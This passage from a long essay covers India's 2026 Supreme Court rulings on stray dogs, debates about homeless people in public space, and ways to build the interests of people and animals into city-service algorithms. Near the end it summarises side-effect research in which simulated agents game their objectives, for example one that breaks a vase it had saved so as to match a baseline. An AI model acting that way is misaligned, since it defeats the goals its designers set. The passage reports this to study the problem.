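On 7 November 2025 the court made an exception that applies across India. Crews must remove every stray dog from schools, hospitals, sports complexes, bus stations and railway stations, sterilise and vaccinate it, and put it in a shelter. They may not return it to where they caught it. The court also ordered fences, regular inspections and permanent stocks of rabies vaccine in hospitals. Fences and vaccine protect people with little harm to dogs, but the ban on return takes dogs away from their homes.

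Animal welfare groups asked the court to change the order. They argued that India's rules of 2023 require crews to release sterilised dogs where they caught them, and that unvaccinated dogs would replace those removed. They also produced an estimate of the shelter space needed:

- India has about 1.55 million schools and other educational institutions. With ten dogs at each, crews would have to remove more than 15 million dogs.
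- At 200 dogs per shelter, the country would need more than 77,000 shelters.
- Food alone, at 40 rupees per dog per day, would cost over 220 billion rupees a year.

The estimate assumes ten dogs at each institution. With one dog at each, the country would still need about 7,700 shelters. The groups warned that authorities with nowhere to put the dogs might kill or mistreat them.

Other applicants wanted the court to go further and include parks and housing estates. They said the number of street dogs had risen from 25 million in the early 2000s to nearly 80 million while sterilise-and-return was official policy. The welfare groups replied that most authorities had never carried out the policy properly, and the court agreed with them on that point.

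### The judgment of 19 May 2026

The court upheld its November order. Mehta reasoned that the rule on returning dogs covers streets and other open public places, but not places such as schools and hospitals, which must be safe and clean to serve their purpose. This reasoning fits a school better than a bus station, which anyone can walk into. The court also approved instructions from the Animal Welfare Board of India, a public body, that extended the removal of dogs to parks, religious sites and tourist spots.

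On shelter capacity, Mehta called the welfare groups' estimate overstated but gave no estimate himself. He said authorities could adapt existing animal shelters and cattle pounds. Later in the judgment, he found India's facilities "wholly ill-equipped" to deal with the growing number of street dogs and ordered at least one working sterilisation centre in every district.

The court refused to appoint an expert committee because it would delay urgent action. This is a serious reason when dogs are biting children. But the court could have let the fencing and vaccine orders take effect while experts counted the dogs at a sample of schools and checked how often new dogs replaced the ones removed.

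Mehta described the task as balancing people's right to life and safety against the legal duty to treat animals humanely. He wrote that animal welfare has "undeniable" constitutional and moral significance, but that when human safety is weighed against it, the balance must "unequivocally tilt" towards people. Many people who care about dogs would accept that priority, but it does not settle which method to use, because the welfare groups also argued that removal could lead to more bites and more rabies. The judgment contains no finding on whether they were right.

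The court also allowed authorities to consider killing dogs in areas with frequent attacks, but only if a vet has assessed them and they are rabid, incurably ill or demonstrably dangerous. It protected officials from most criminal complaints when they carry out its orders in good faith. This may help nervous officials to act, but it could also make it harder to hold someone to account for carelessness.

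### What has happened since

The Supreme Court assigned the monitoring to India's High Courts. The Delhi High Court opened its case in July (Thapliyal, 2026, *'Common Man Is Really Troubled'*). By October it had concluded that the public was suffering because the authorities were apparently not following the Supreme Court's directions strictly (Thapliyal, 2026, *Public Suffering Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions*).

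Other High Courts have asked for regular figures. In September, the Kerala High Court ordered monthly reports on whether local bodies were complying, according to Jennath's *Kerala High Court Calls For Monthly Compliance Report From Local Bodies* (2026). In November, the High Court for Punjab, Haryana and Chandigarh told the authorities to publish their sterilisation figures online every month, according to Hindustan Times' *HC orders monthly sterilisation reports from Punjab, Haryana, Chandigarh* (2026). In Jharkhand High Court's *Unknown vs The State Of Jharkhand And Others* (2026), the progress the state described includes instructing departments and appointing a responsible officer. These steps may be necessary, but they do not show that anyone is safer.

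Hindustan Times' *Stray-dog attacks* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the Supreme Court found that civic bodies had not complied with its directions, and listed the case for 20 January. The court told the authorities in Indore and Surat to explain why it should not act against them. *SC issues notices to Indore, Surat civic bodies over stray dog attacks* (Mohanty, 2026) adds that the national highways authority had asked the court to clarify what the May judgment required of it. More than a year after the first order, the court was still asking for a table showing who had done what.

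### How dogs' interests entered the case

The court protected the dogs' interests mainly by limiting how people may treat them. Crews may not kill healthy, harmless dogs, and the November order requires food, water and veterinary care for animals taken off highways. The court did not ask whether a dog would be better off in a shelter or on its street. Welfare groups had objected that the Animal Welfare Board's shelter instructions lacked behavioural assessments, veterinary supervision and rules on which dogs could live together. Having decided that dogs have no absolute right to return, the court upheld the instructions without answering those objections.

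Only people could raise these interests, and the judgment makes doing so riskier for some of them. Groups that feed or look after dogs on a campus must now accept legal liability for injuries. The court let a law university in Hyderabad try sterilising dogs and returning them to its campus, on the condition that its Animal Law Centre would be liable for any bite. A bite victim deserves compensation, and someone who encourages dogs to stay should perhaps contribute. But a student group that cannot afford the liability will stop looking after the dogs, and it may have been the only one keeping track of which were ill.

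Sterilisation can involve cruelty. In July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a request for orders to prevent cruelty in sterilisation centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Rejects Plea Seeking Direction to Prevent Cruelty to Dogs* (2026). The request also asked the court to stop authorities from hiring groups without valid recognition from the Animal Welfare Board. Mehta had cited a news report that a group in Madhya Pradesh had stockpiled 795 dog reproductive organs to bill for the same operations repeatedly. He advised authorities to check such groups' records and audit their work. Counting ear-notched dogs along fixed routes, as the Goa surveyors did, would also be a way to check the bills.

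Some violence against dogs happens outside any official programme. In November 2026, police in Telangana opened a case over the alleged killing of ten dogs by hired men, according to Deccan Chronicle's *10 Stray Dogs Allegedly Beaten To Death By Hired Individuals* (2026). The report does not connect the case with the court's orders. The authorities would have to count such killings to learn whether they become more common as removal spreads.

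The form that states must use to report their compliance has 28 items, covering sterilisations, vaccinations, staff, budgets, removals, feeding areas and arrangements for adoption. It has no items for how many dogs are in shelters, how many fell ill or how many died, although a register of individual dogs like the one Mumbai plans could supply those numbers. It has an item for whether there is a helpline for reporting bites, but none for the number of people bitten by dogs or the number who have died of rabies.

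## Decide whose interests count and who speaks for them

Official forms record bitten children or dead dogs only if somebody argues that they should. That takes a moral judgement about whose interests count, and then a person with the time and authority to speak up for them. Lawyers call the right to bring a claim *standing*, and the word can be extended to any interest that a decision-maker has to consider. The wheelchair user and the man in the tent can both have standing in a decision about the same pavement, but that doesn't guarantee that either will get what they want.

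### Somewhere to sleep

Waldron (1991), in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom*, defends the man's claim by arguing that anything a person does must happen somewhere, so the man is free to sleep only if there is a place where he may sleep. He has no private place that he can use without its owner's permission, so he depends on streets, parks and other public places. If the city bans sleeping in all of those, there is nowhere he is allowed to sleep.

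Waldron argues that the man lacks freedom itself, not only the means to use it. The man is able to climb a garden wall, but the owner can call the police, who may drag him out, and being stopped by force is a loss of freedom even on the narrowest definition. Waldron is willing to grant that nobody intends the man to have nowhere to go, since each owner only wants him to go somewhere else. But a council that bans sleeping in public knows how owners behave, and people can be reckless without meaning harm. The man is also legally free to rent a flat, but he needs to sleep and wash while he looks for one, and landlords and employers are less likely to accept somebody who has done neither.

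Waldron accepts that rules may stop one person's use of a public place from blocking another's, so the four people by the bus stop have no right to obstruct a wheelchair. He argues that they need somewhere they may sleep, not that they may sleep on any bench they like. He also thinks that more public lavatories would make an immense difference to their freedom and dignity.

### Keeping shared places open to everyone

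Five years later, Ellickson argued in *Controlling Chronic Misconduct in City Spaces* that anyone can spoil a place that is open to all, and that it stays open to all only if people follow rules there. His two examples are deliberately mild. A polite beggar stands outside the same restaurant every day, and a mentally ill man dozes all day on a bench in a city square. Neither does much harm to any one passer-by, but thousands of people may pass, day after day, and some of them stop coming.

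If 2,000 people pass the bench each day and each loses the equivalent of ten seconds' enjoyment, together they lose about five and a half hours. Philosophers disagree about whether a total like that can outweigh one man's sleep. Ellickson's legal test for a nuisance adds up small annoyances, as does any system that counts complaints. Waldron looks at what a single person stands to lose, which in this case is sleep he cannot do without.

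Ellickson also objects to siding automatically with the poorest person present, since other poor people use the street too, often more than the rich do. He cites Wesley Skogan's surveys, in which richer and poorer respondents gave very similar assessments of street disorder (a correlation of 0.88), as did Black and white respondents (0.87). This is good evidence that they see the same problem, but not that they want the same thing done about the man on the bench.

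Ellickson imagines a city centre with three zones to show how rules could vary from place to place. In the green zone, 5% of the area, the rules would ban even occasional begging or dozing on benches, for the sake of frail people and small children. In the yellow zone, 90% of the area, people could do these things occasionally but not day after day. In the red zone, the other 5%, they could do them every day. Some cities had already tried something similar for sleeping. Orlando, Florida, had built a pavilion with a heated floor for up to 700 people.

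In a footnote, Ellickson complains that Waldron writes as if every ban on sleeping covered the whole city. The complaint is partly fair, since Waldron's conclusion fails if a homeless person may sleep two streets away. But such bans did exist. Waldron quotes an ordinance from St Petersburg, Florida, that banned sleeping in any "street, park, wharf or other public place".

Waldron and Ellickson are closer than they seem, since both insist that people on the street make choices. Waldron concludes that the city should let them look after themselves, and Ellickson that it may hold them to the same rules as everyone else. But Ellickson also concedes that the burden of keeping a man off the benches in 95% of the centre depends on how satisfactory the other 5% is. So a city can settle part of the dispute by counting. If 100 people sleep outside and the permitted area has room for 40, the rules leave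 at least 60 with nowhere to go, and Waldron's argument applies to them. The city also has to count the people who live beside the permitted area. If it chooses a poor district, Ellickson's point about poor residents applies to them.

More recently, Pollack's article in the *William & Mary Law Review* added to the list of claims. People also use pavements for transport, trade, recreation and art, and every use of such a small space threatens the others. Pollack wants cities to deal with homelessness as part of managing all these demands, build more affordable housing and remove unnecessary car parks. Before moving a tent, a city that followed this advice would check whether café tables had narrowed the pavement.

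### Do street dogs have a claim of their own?

Street dogs also depend on public places, but Waldron's argument doesn't easily extend to them because it concerns people who can make plans and follow rules. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse, in *AI Ethics: The Case for Including Animals* (2022), argue that animals' interests count because animals can suffer. They note that work on AI ethics has mostly ignored animals, even though AI affects them, for example through self-driving cars and factory farms. On this view, a dog's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person, but a dog's life isn't necessarily worth as much as a child's, since a child may have much more to lose.

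In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as communities with their own territory. Many other animals, such as pigeons, squirrels and feral cats, live among people without being in their care. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare these animals to long-term foreign residents, who lack full citizenship but have a right to stay. They accept that people may discourage more such animals from moving in, for example with barriers.

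The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about shelters. Smith and colleagues used scores from Italian vets, who rated a shelter dog's welfare above that of an unneutered street dog. If only suffering counts, taking the dog to a decent shelter could be kind, but if the dog also has a right to stay, the crew has taken a resident from its home. Street dogs are a hard case for *Zoopolis* too, because a dog fed by everyone on a lane is partly a pet.

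Many people hold that human safety comes first, as India's Supreme Court did in May 2026. If a city applies this literally, any gain in human safety outweighs any harm to dogs. Suppose that vaccinating dogs and fencing schools would prevent 50 bites in a district, and that killing 400 dogs would prevent 51. The city would have to kill the dogs to prevent one more bite. The court did not go that far, since it limited which dogs authorities may kill. Most people who put humans first probably mean that a serious bite counts for far more than harm to a dog, but not infinitely more.

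Dogs matter even under the literal rule. If both programmes prevented 50 bites, human safety would give no reason to prefer either, and the choice would depend on the 400 dogs. But the city could take them into account only if it had estimated how many would die.

### Who gave the engineer this power?

Suppose an engineer is persuaded by these arguments and quietly enters a weight of five for each person a crew moves on. In the bus-stop example, that keeps the crew away from the tents, while a weight of two would have sent it there, but nobody voted for either number. Teir (1998) complained that advocates for homeless people were inviting judges to take power from city councils. An engineer has even less right to that power than a judge, who must hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can reject.

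The objection is right about the secrecy, but it can't justify leaving out the people in the tents. Leaving them out gives their interests a weight of zero, which nobody voted for either. The engineer can show the council what the crew would do with weights of zero, two and five, and let the council choose in public.

Even a public vote can neglect people. Waldron points out that the legislators who ban sleeping in public answer to voters who have somewhere else to sleep. Children and dogs can't vote. A vote may also give a partial picture of what the majority wants. In 1994, voters in three of California's most liberal cities made their officials act against street disorder. Around the same time, according to Ellickson, large majorities told pollsters that they would support higher taxes to help the homeless. A council that considered only the vote might conclude that voters simply wanted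 homeless people gone.

### What homeless people noticed about a housing algorithm

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked people with no training in AI to criticise a system already in use. The system helps a US county decide who gets housing, because the county can house fewer than half of its homeless people. When someone applies, the software looks up their records and considers three events that could happen in the next 12 months if they stay homeless. These are more than four emergency room visits, a stay in a mental hospital at public expense, and a jail booking. The software estimates the chance of each and turns the estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which staff use to choose a waiting list for the person.

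The county had a humane reason for the change. Its old questionnaire asked people whether they had exchanged sex for money or carried drugs for someone, and officials worried that answering would make people relive bad experiences.

The researchers met separately with 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five people from charities. Sessions averaged 108 minutes, and each participant received $60. The researchers had drawn a comic strip for each of eight parts of the system, from its goal to the way the county gathers feedback. Each strip introduced a choice the designers had faced and ended with a blank panel, where participants could say what they would do. The researchers then shared anonymous answers from other participants, and finally revealed what the county had done. The pictures helped people who had trouble reading, and the anonymous answers let homeless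 people and officials disagree without facing each other.

The participants found faults that a specialist would take seriously. A man who had been homeless thought the system favoured "people that are causing problems for others in society" over people who suffer quietly. A charity worker noticed that hospital stays cost powerful institutions money, so the score might measure expense more than harm. A county worker described someone who visits the emergency room every week, then stops going and moves into a tent. That person's health has probably worsened, even though the record shows fewer visits.

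They also disagreed about whether the system should consider race. One charity worker asked how it could be fair if it ignored race, but several homeless participants, including one who was African American, wanted it to do so. If the county had put just one of these people on a board, it would have heard only one side.

The county used to hear more of this, when charity workers could discuss the old questionnaire at least once a year. Before the algorithm came into use, officials held some focus groups and information sessions, but participants remembered no follow-up. Some officials doubted that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about it. One worker, who had to tell people their scores, said the developers had warned a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

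Kuo and colleagues did not compare the scores with what later happened to people, so the study shows that participants can identify plausible faults, but it does not show how much harm those faults did. They also recruited homeless people through county workers and charities, and probably missed those who avoid both. A medical worker in the study made the same criticism of the algorithm, saying the county should worry about "who's not in the waiting room".

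The interviews took place more than two years after the county began using the system. Kuo and colleagues advise starting earlier, because developers who have already spent a lot may consider only small changes. Some charity workers contacted the county afterwards, hoping to improve the system, but nothing obliged the county to act on what they said.

### Letting people's models vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let participants vote as well as give their views. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

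Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the food. The recipients differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. From these choices, software estimated how much each factor mattered to that participant. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and pick whichever model matched their views better. Of the 15 who reached this last step, 10 picked the model the software had learned from their choices.

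When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. In each ranking of m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points. A staff member then sees the twelve recipients with the most points overall and makes the final choice.

The participants thought some groups should have more votes than others, and the researchers used the average of their suggestions. The last column shows each group's share divided by its number of models.

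| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |
| People who eat the food | 0 | 0% | – |

One employee's model counted about five times as much as a food pantry's. Nearly all the participants wanted staff to have the largest share of the votes, because staff know the whole operation. But a share that big can decide the result. Suppose staff have 46 of 100 votes and rank three recipients A, C, B, while everyone else ranks them B, A, C. If each vote gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, A wins by 146 points to 108, even though B is the first choice on 54 votes. If staff had put B second instead of last, B would have won by 154 to 146. A city department with 46% of the votes could often get its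 way like this while truthfully saying that everybody had taken part.

The researchers tested the method on records of 1,760 past donations. *WeBuildAI* reports that the half of recipients that got the least would have received about 20% of donations, compared with 5% when staff chose. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The results are impressive, but they come from a simulation that included only some of the practical constraints staff face.

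The people who ate the food had no vote, and staff of the recipient organisations represented them. One of those organisations was an animal shelter, whose representative came only to the first session. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who ate the food usually don't know how it reaches them and that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for them. The researchers planned to look for ways to include them.

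Representatives like these can be wrong about people they know well. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers wanted short drives above all, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs just as much weight. One employee said that "you end up hearing from the people who care". A pantry worker can misjudge a hungry family in the same way.

The *BFR Participation Framework* (2019), from the food charity Boulder Food Rescue, describes how people who receive food can also give feedback, volunteer and help make decisions about the programme. A city could invite people in camps to do the same, but it would first have to find them and convince them that coming forward would not lead to their camp being cleared.

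### Seats, guardians and welfare boards

Giving homeless people seats on a board involves them for longer than interviewing them does. US federal rules issued in 2012 required the boards that plan local homeless services to include at least one person who is or has been homeless. On a board of fifteen, the other fourteen can outvote that person, who may first hear of new software after the city has signed the contract. Two or three such members would have more influence, especially if they could put items on the agenda and see draft contracts. The city should pay them, since the other members often attend as part of their jobs. But someone who needs the fee may hesitate to criticise the city, so homeless people's own groups should choose these members, and officials should not be able to dismiss them.

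A person can act for a dog, which can't sit on a board itself. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for forests, rivers and other natural objects, much as they do for people who can't manage their own affairs. A guardian could go to court over damage and ensure any compensation went towards repairing it. Critics objected that nobody can know what a forest needs. Stone replied that people can recognise some of the needs of natural objects, giving the example of knowing when his lawn needed water.

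A guardian has much more evidence about what a dog needs than about what a lawn needs, because people can see whether the dog eats, limps or runs away from them. It is harder to tell whether the dog is better off on a dangerous street or in a safe cage. A vet and the woman in Delhi who hides medicine in bread might sincerely disagree about that.

Guardians also have their own interests. A group that earns a fee for every sterilisation has an incentive to believe that sterilisation is best for dogs.

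Animal welfare boards are permanent and have expertise, but a state board may be reluctant to oppose the state. In India, private welfare groups objected to the Animal Welfare Board's instructions. The board may have believed in good faith that the instructions were necessary, but the dogs would have had no advocate in that dispute if only the board had been allowed to speak for them. An official board should therefore have to publish its reasons, and an independent guardian should be able to challenge them.

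### How to list the parties and name their spokespeople

A city can do most of this before it asks companies for bids.

1. Write down everything the system could lead to, such as a letter, a fine, a tow, a sweep or the capture of a dog. Next to each, put who gains and who loses, including people who wait longer because the crew is somewhere else.
2. Look for people and animals that the records miss. Visit at night and early in the morning, and ask outreach workers, teachers, clinics and the people who feed strays.
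3. Note the worst that each party could lose and whether anyone could put it right. A late repair is a nuisance, but a lost wheelchair or a dead dog is much worse.
4. Let people who can speak for themselves choose their own spokespeople, and have at least two for each group, because they will not all agree. For a small child or an animal, name somebody who knows it and somebody with relevant training.
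5. Publish who employs each spokesperson and who pays them. Nobody should speak for dogs while earning money from catching or sterilising them.
6. Show the spokespeople the draft specification while the city can still change it. Give each of them a written answer, and let any of them ask for a public hearing.
7. Ask some members of each group whether their spokesperson has represented them well. For animals, compare what the guardian predicted with what happened.
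8. Send the whole list to the elected council, with the disagreements left in, and have the council decide on the weights and constraints.

At the bus stop, the list might begin like this:

| Party | Who could speak | What they might get wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four people in tents | Two people whom the four choose | The most confident may speak only for themselves | An outreach worker talks to the others in private |
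| Wheelchair users | A local disability group | Its members may not use that street | Travel the route with people who do |
| Residents who complained | Two callers, picked by lot | They may want different things, such as help for the people or their removal | Read a sample of the complaints in full |
| Residents who did not complain | A random sample of households | They may be too polite to admit that they dislike the tents | Use an anonymous survey |
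| Children who catch the bus | Their parents, and the children themselves | Parents may be more frightened than the children, or less | Ask the children separately |
| The stray dog | A vet with no city contract, and anyone who feeds it | The vet may see only its health, and the feeder may want to keep it nearby | Record its condition and any bites |

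## Write the missing interests into the system

Once a council has decided whose interests count, an engineer has to turn the decision into something software can calculate. There are several ways to do this, and they can send the same crew to different places. The invented city with 100 crew-hours makes it possible to compare them. There, a 5-hour sweep ends 10 complaints and moves 8 people on, and a 20-hour outreach visit ends 12 complaints and houses 3 people. If the crew makes x sweeps and spends all its other hours on visits, the results are:

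- complaints ended = 60 + 7x
- removals = 8x
- people housed = 15 − 0.75x

Each extra sweep ends 7 more complaints but means 8 more removals and three-quarters of a room less. Economists call all these plans Pareto-optimal because no change would help one side without hurting the other. Kulynych and colleagues point out that this isn't enough to make a plan fair, and the city still has to choose among them.

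### Count a better outcome

A city can keep its software and change what it counts, for example to complaints that stay closed for a month. For housing, a good measure is

score = people indoors after six months − people who would have been indoors anyway

If 15 people from a camp are indoors after six months and 10 would have been indoors without help, the programme scores 5. To calculate this, somebody has to find the people again and compare them with similar people the programme did not reach.

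That is slow and costly, so officials are likely to settle for something easier to record. New York's 2022 programme would score well if it were judged by the number of people it reached, which was more than 2,000, but only 3 of them got permanent housing.

Once a measure matters, staff also find easy ways to raise it. If the city counts offers of shelter, a crew can offer everyone a bed in a dormitory across town that doesn't take couples or dogs, and repeat the offer every week. To prevent this, the city could count each person only once, and count an offer only if the bed is free that night and the person may bring their partner, pet and belongings. If the city instead counts people housed, staff may choose those who are easiest to house, so it should publish separate results for people with serious illnesses or long histories of homelessness.

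### Put a weight on each person moved

Nokhiz and colleagues show how to add outsiders' gains and losses to an existing objective. The system minimises

f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x)

where f is the organisation's own cost, E⁻ is the harm to outsiders, E⁺ is the benefit to them, and γ and δ are weights.

For the 100-hour example, suppose the city uses one weight, w, measured in complaints. It scores each person moved on as −w and each person housed as +w. With y as the number of visits, the system now maximises

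10x + 12y − 8wx + 3wy

An hour of sweeping is worth 2 − 1.6w and an hour of outreach is worth 0.6 + 0.15w, so the two are equal when w = 0.8. The best plan is 20 sweeps if w is lower than that and five outreach visits if it is higher. The five visits end 60 complaints and house 15 people.

The plan switches from all sweeps to all outreach because every sweep in the example is as productive as the last, so if outreach is the better use of one hour, it is the better use of every hour. A city will move people on 160 times if it sets w at 0.79 and not at all if it sets w at 0.81, but no survey or council debate could measure the weight that precisely.

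Diminishing returns make the change more gradual. Suppose the first sweep ends 10 complaints, the second 9.5, the third 9, and so on. With w = 0.6, the best plan is 4 sweeps and 4 visits. Raising w to 0.7 removes two more sweeps. Before choosing a weight, the city should therefore run the software with a range of weights to see where the plan changes sharply.

Nokhiz and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight γ after seeing the harm, by a step that depends on what stakeholders say. The step is η × ∂E⁻/∂x, where the derivative is the extra harm from one more unit of an action. Each sweep moves 8 people, so if η is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.08 at every review. If the city starts from zero and puts a weight only on removals, the crew will keep making 20 sweeps through ten reviews, then switch entirely to outreach at the eleventh. The people consulted would see no effect for ten reviews, and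 callers would then lose all their sweeps at once.

The same paper mentions taxes. A city could charge the department for each removal and spend the money on outreach. The calculation would be much the same, but the charge would still apply when staff overrode the software. It would also give staff a reason to underreport removals.

### Set a limit instead

Suppose the council allows at most 32 removals. The crew makes 4 sweeps and 4 visits, ending 88 complaints and housing 12 people. If the council allowed 8 more removals, the crew could make one more sweep and end 7 more complaints. The limit therefore costs 0.875 complaints for each person spared. (This is slightly more than 0.8 because w also takes account of the room lost with each extra sweep, and 7 divided by 8.75 is 0.8.)

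A cap stops the sweeps at a fixed number of removals, however well they score, so it doesn't overturn the whole plan. Tightening it to 24 removals cuts one sweep. Councillors may also find "32 removals" easier to discuss than "a weight of 0.8", but they should ask how much the limit lowers the plan's score, which the software can calculate.

Limits also have weaknesses. Laufer and colleagues observe that a limit gives no reason to prefer one permitted plan to another, and that the best solution tends to "bump up against" it. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will probably include the minimum, and a cap of 32 removals is likely to produce 32 removals.

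They also contrast a private transport company that maximises profit while meeting a minimum standard of access with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both consider access and money, but they could provide residents with very different services. The city with the crew has a similar choice. It could end as many complaints as possible with at most 32 removals, or house as many people as possible while ending at least 88 complaints. With 100 hours, both rules lead to 4 sweeps and 4 visits. If the city adds 20 hours, removals stay at 32 under the first rule but fall to about 18 under the second, because the extra outreach ends some of the complaints that sweeps used to end.

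A total cap also allows a crew to move the same eight people four times. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives rules that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and illustrates them with people's real preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution. A city could apply such a rule by forbidding crews to move anyone more than once a month.

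Some limits are too rigid. A rule that crews may never move anyone who has no bed to go to could leave people beside a leaking gas pipe. The city needs an exception for emergencies, but a manager under pressure will be tempted to call more camps urgent. Somebody outside the department should therefore approve each exception.

### Help the worst off, or multiply the gains

Adding up scores can hide who gets what. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a population where half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0. The total is the same as if everyone had 0.5.

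*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests based on game theory, compares three ways of combining what two parties receive, r and c:

- Total welfare is r + c.
- The worst-off rule uses the smaller of r and c.
- Nash welfare is (r − r₀) × (c − c₀), where r₀ and c₀ are the lowest payoffs each party could get.

The three rules agree in most of the paper's games. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, one driver swerving often scores as high on total welfare as both swerving. The other two rules favour only the outcome in which both swerve.

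Applying Nash welfare to the crew means treating the callers as one party and the people in the camps as the other. The callers' worst plan is all outreach, so x sweeps gain them 7x complaints. The camps' score is the number of people housed minus removals. Their worst plan is 20 sweeps, so x sweeps gain them 8.75 × (20 − x). The product of the two gains is largest at x = 10, which means 10 sweeps and two and a half visits, or 20 sweeps and 5 visits over two rounds. Because the gains are multiplied, nobody has to decide how many complaints equal a removal. If the city counted every complaint twice, all the products would double and the same plan would win.

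But the best plan depends on the baseline from which each side measures its gain. If the baseline is a city that does nothing, the best plan is five visits. If it is last year's 12 sweeps and 2 visits, every change makes one side worse off, so last year's plan stays. An official who seems to be choosing a neutral baseline may therefore be choosing the plan, so the council should vote on the baseline too.

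The worst-off rule has a different problem. If being moved on is the worst thing that can happen to anybody, the rule favours five visits. But if at least one removal is unavoidable, it ranks moving one person and moving 160 people once each as equally bad. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* also notes that one person with zero welfare reduces both the worst-off score and the Nash product to zero. If one very ill man's welfare stays at zero under every plan, neither rule can choose between plans for everyone else.

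Nash welfare can be hard to calculate in larger problems. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a system learning by trial and error, even a nearly optimal solution is in general impractical to compute. Their learning method still scored higher on Nash welfare than methods using weighted sums.

More recent experiments show what the rule can achieve. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained groups of AI agents to play games that mix cooperation with self-interest. In an apple-collecting game, the method that collected the most apples gathered 1,405 and had a Nash welfare of 65. The method with the highest Nash welfare gathered 1,353, less than 4% fewer, but scored 270 because it shared the apples far more evenly.

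In another game, choosing by Nash welfare made the agents equal by reducing how much they produced. A city could also make its districts equal by serving them all badly, so it should check the total as well. The paper's version of Nash welfare also includes an offset of 5, and one setting chosen with it left an agent with nothing. Adding a constant to everyone's score stops one zero from making the whole product zero, but it also removes some of the protection that multiplying was meant to give the poorest person.

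### Make the system pay for side effects

With all these methods, somebody has to name the interest first. Researchers have also tried to design penalties for harms that nobody listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. They show that an obvious choice of baseline can go badly wrong.

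If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the system may try to stop other people from changing it. In one simulation, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. A city system with this baseline might resist a man's move from his tent into a flat.

A system may undo its own good work if the baseline is the world in which it never acted. In another simulation, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. The equivalent would be to earn the reward for finding the man a flat and then evict him. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both faults by comparing each action only with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step.

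They also propose a better measure of the change, called relative reachability:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

R is how easily the agent can reach state s. The penalty is the average loss of reachable states, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one. Some earlier measures gave both the same penalty.

In a related method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent a set of other goals, often random ones. The agent pays for any action that changes how well it could achieve them. With n such goals, the reward is

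R(s, a) − (λ ÷ n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how much of goal i the agent can expect to achieve after an action. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in a game where careless moves destroy patterns of living cells. On one task, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. On another, it avoided only a quarter of them. When the researchers raised λ too far, the agent stopped moving at all.

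Measuring a plan's side effects against doing nothing favours whatever already exists, including tents that block a pavement, a man with no bed and a dog in a filthy pound. A crew that stayed in its depot would avoid side effects, but the kerb would stay broken. A city could instead compare each plan with a decent ordinary service that includes a clear path, a toilet and an offer of a room. Leaving any of these out would then count against the system.

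Both methods also measure what the *agent* could do afterwards. A crew can reach the bus stop just as easily after clearing the tents, so the penalty could miss much of what the four people have lost.

### Reward what other people can still do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, turned the question to what others could do. When their agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

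γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

V(s′) is how well someone else can expect to do from state s′ onward. It may be unclear who that is or what they want, so the agent averages over several possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to other people, and α₁ sets the weight on its own reward.

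In their main experiment, two agents in a simple computer world each have to make a box. The factory has only one key.

| Caring coefficient α₂ (α₁ = 1) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
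| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. A small weight may also correct some neglect by city crews, such as failing to spend a few minutes looking for someone's medication. In the 100-hour example, sparing people means resolving many fewer complaints, so a tiny weight changes nothing.

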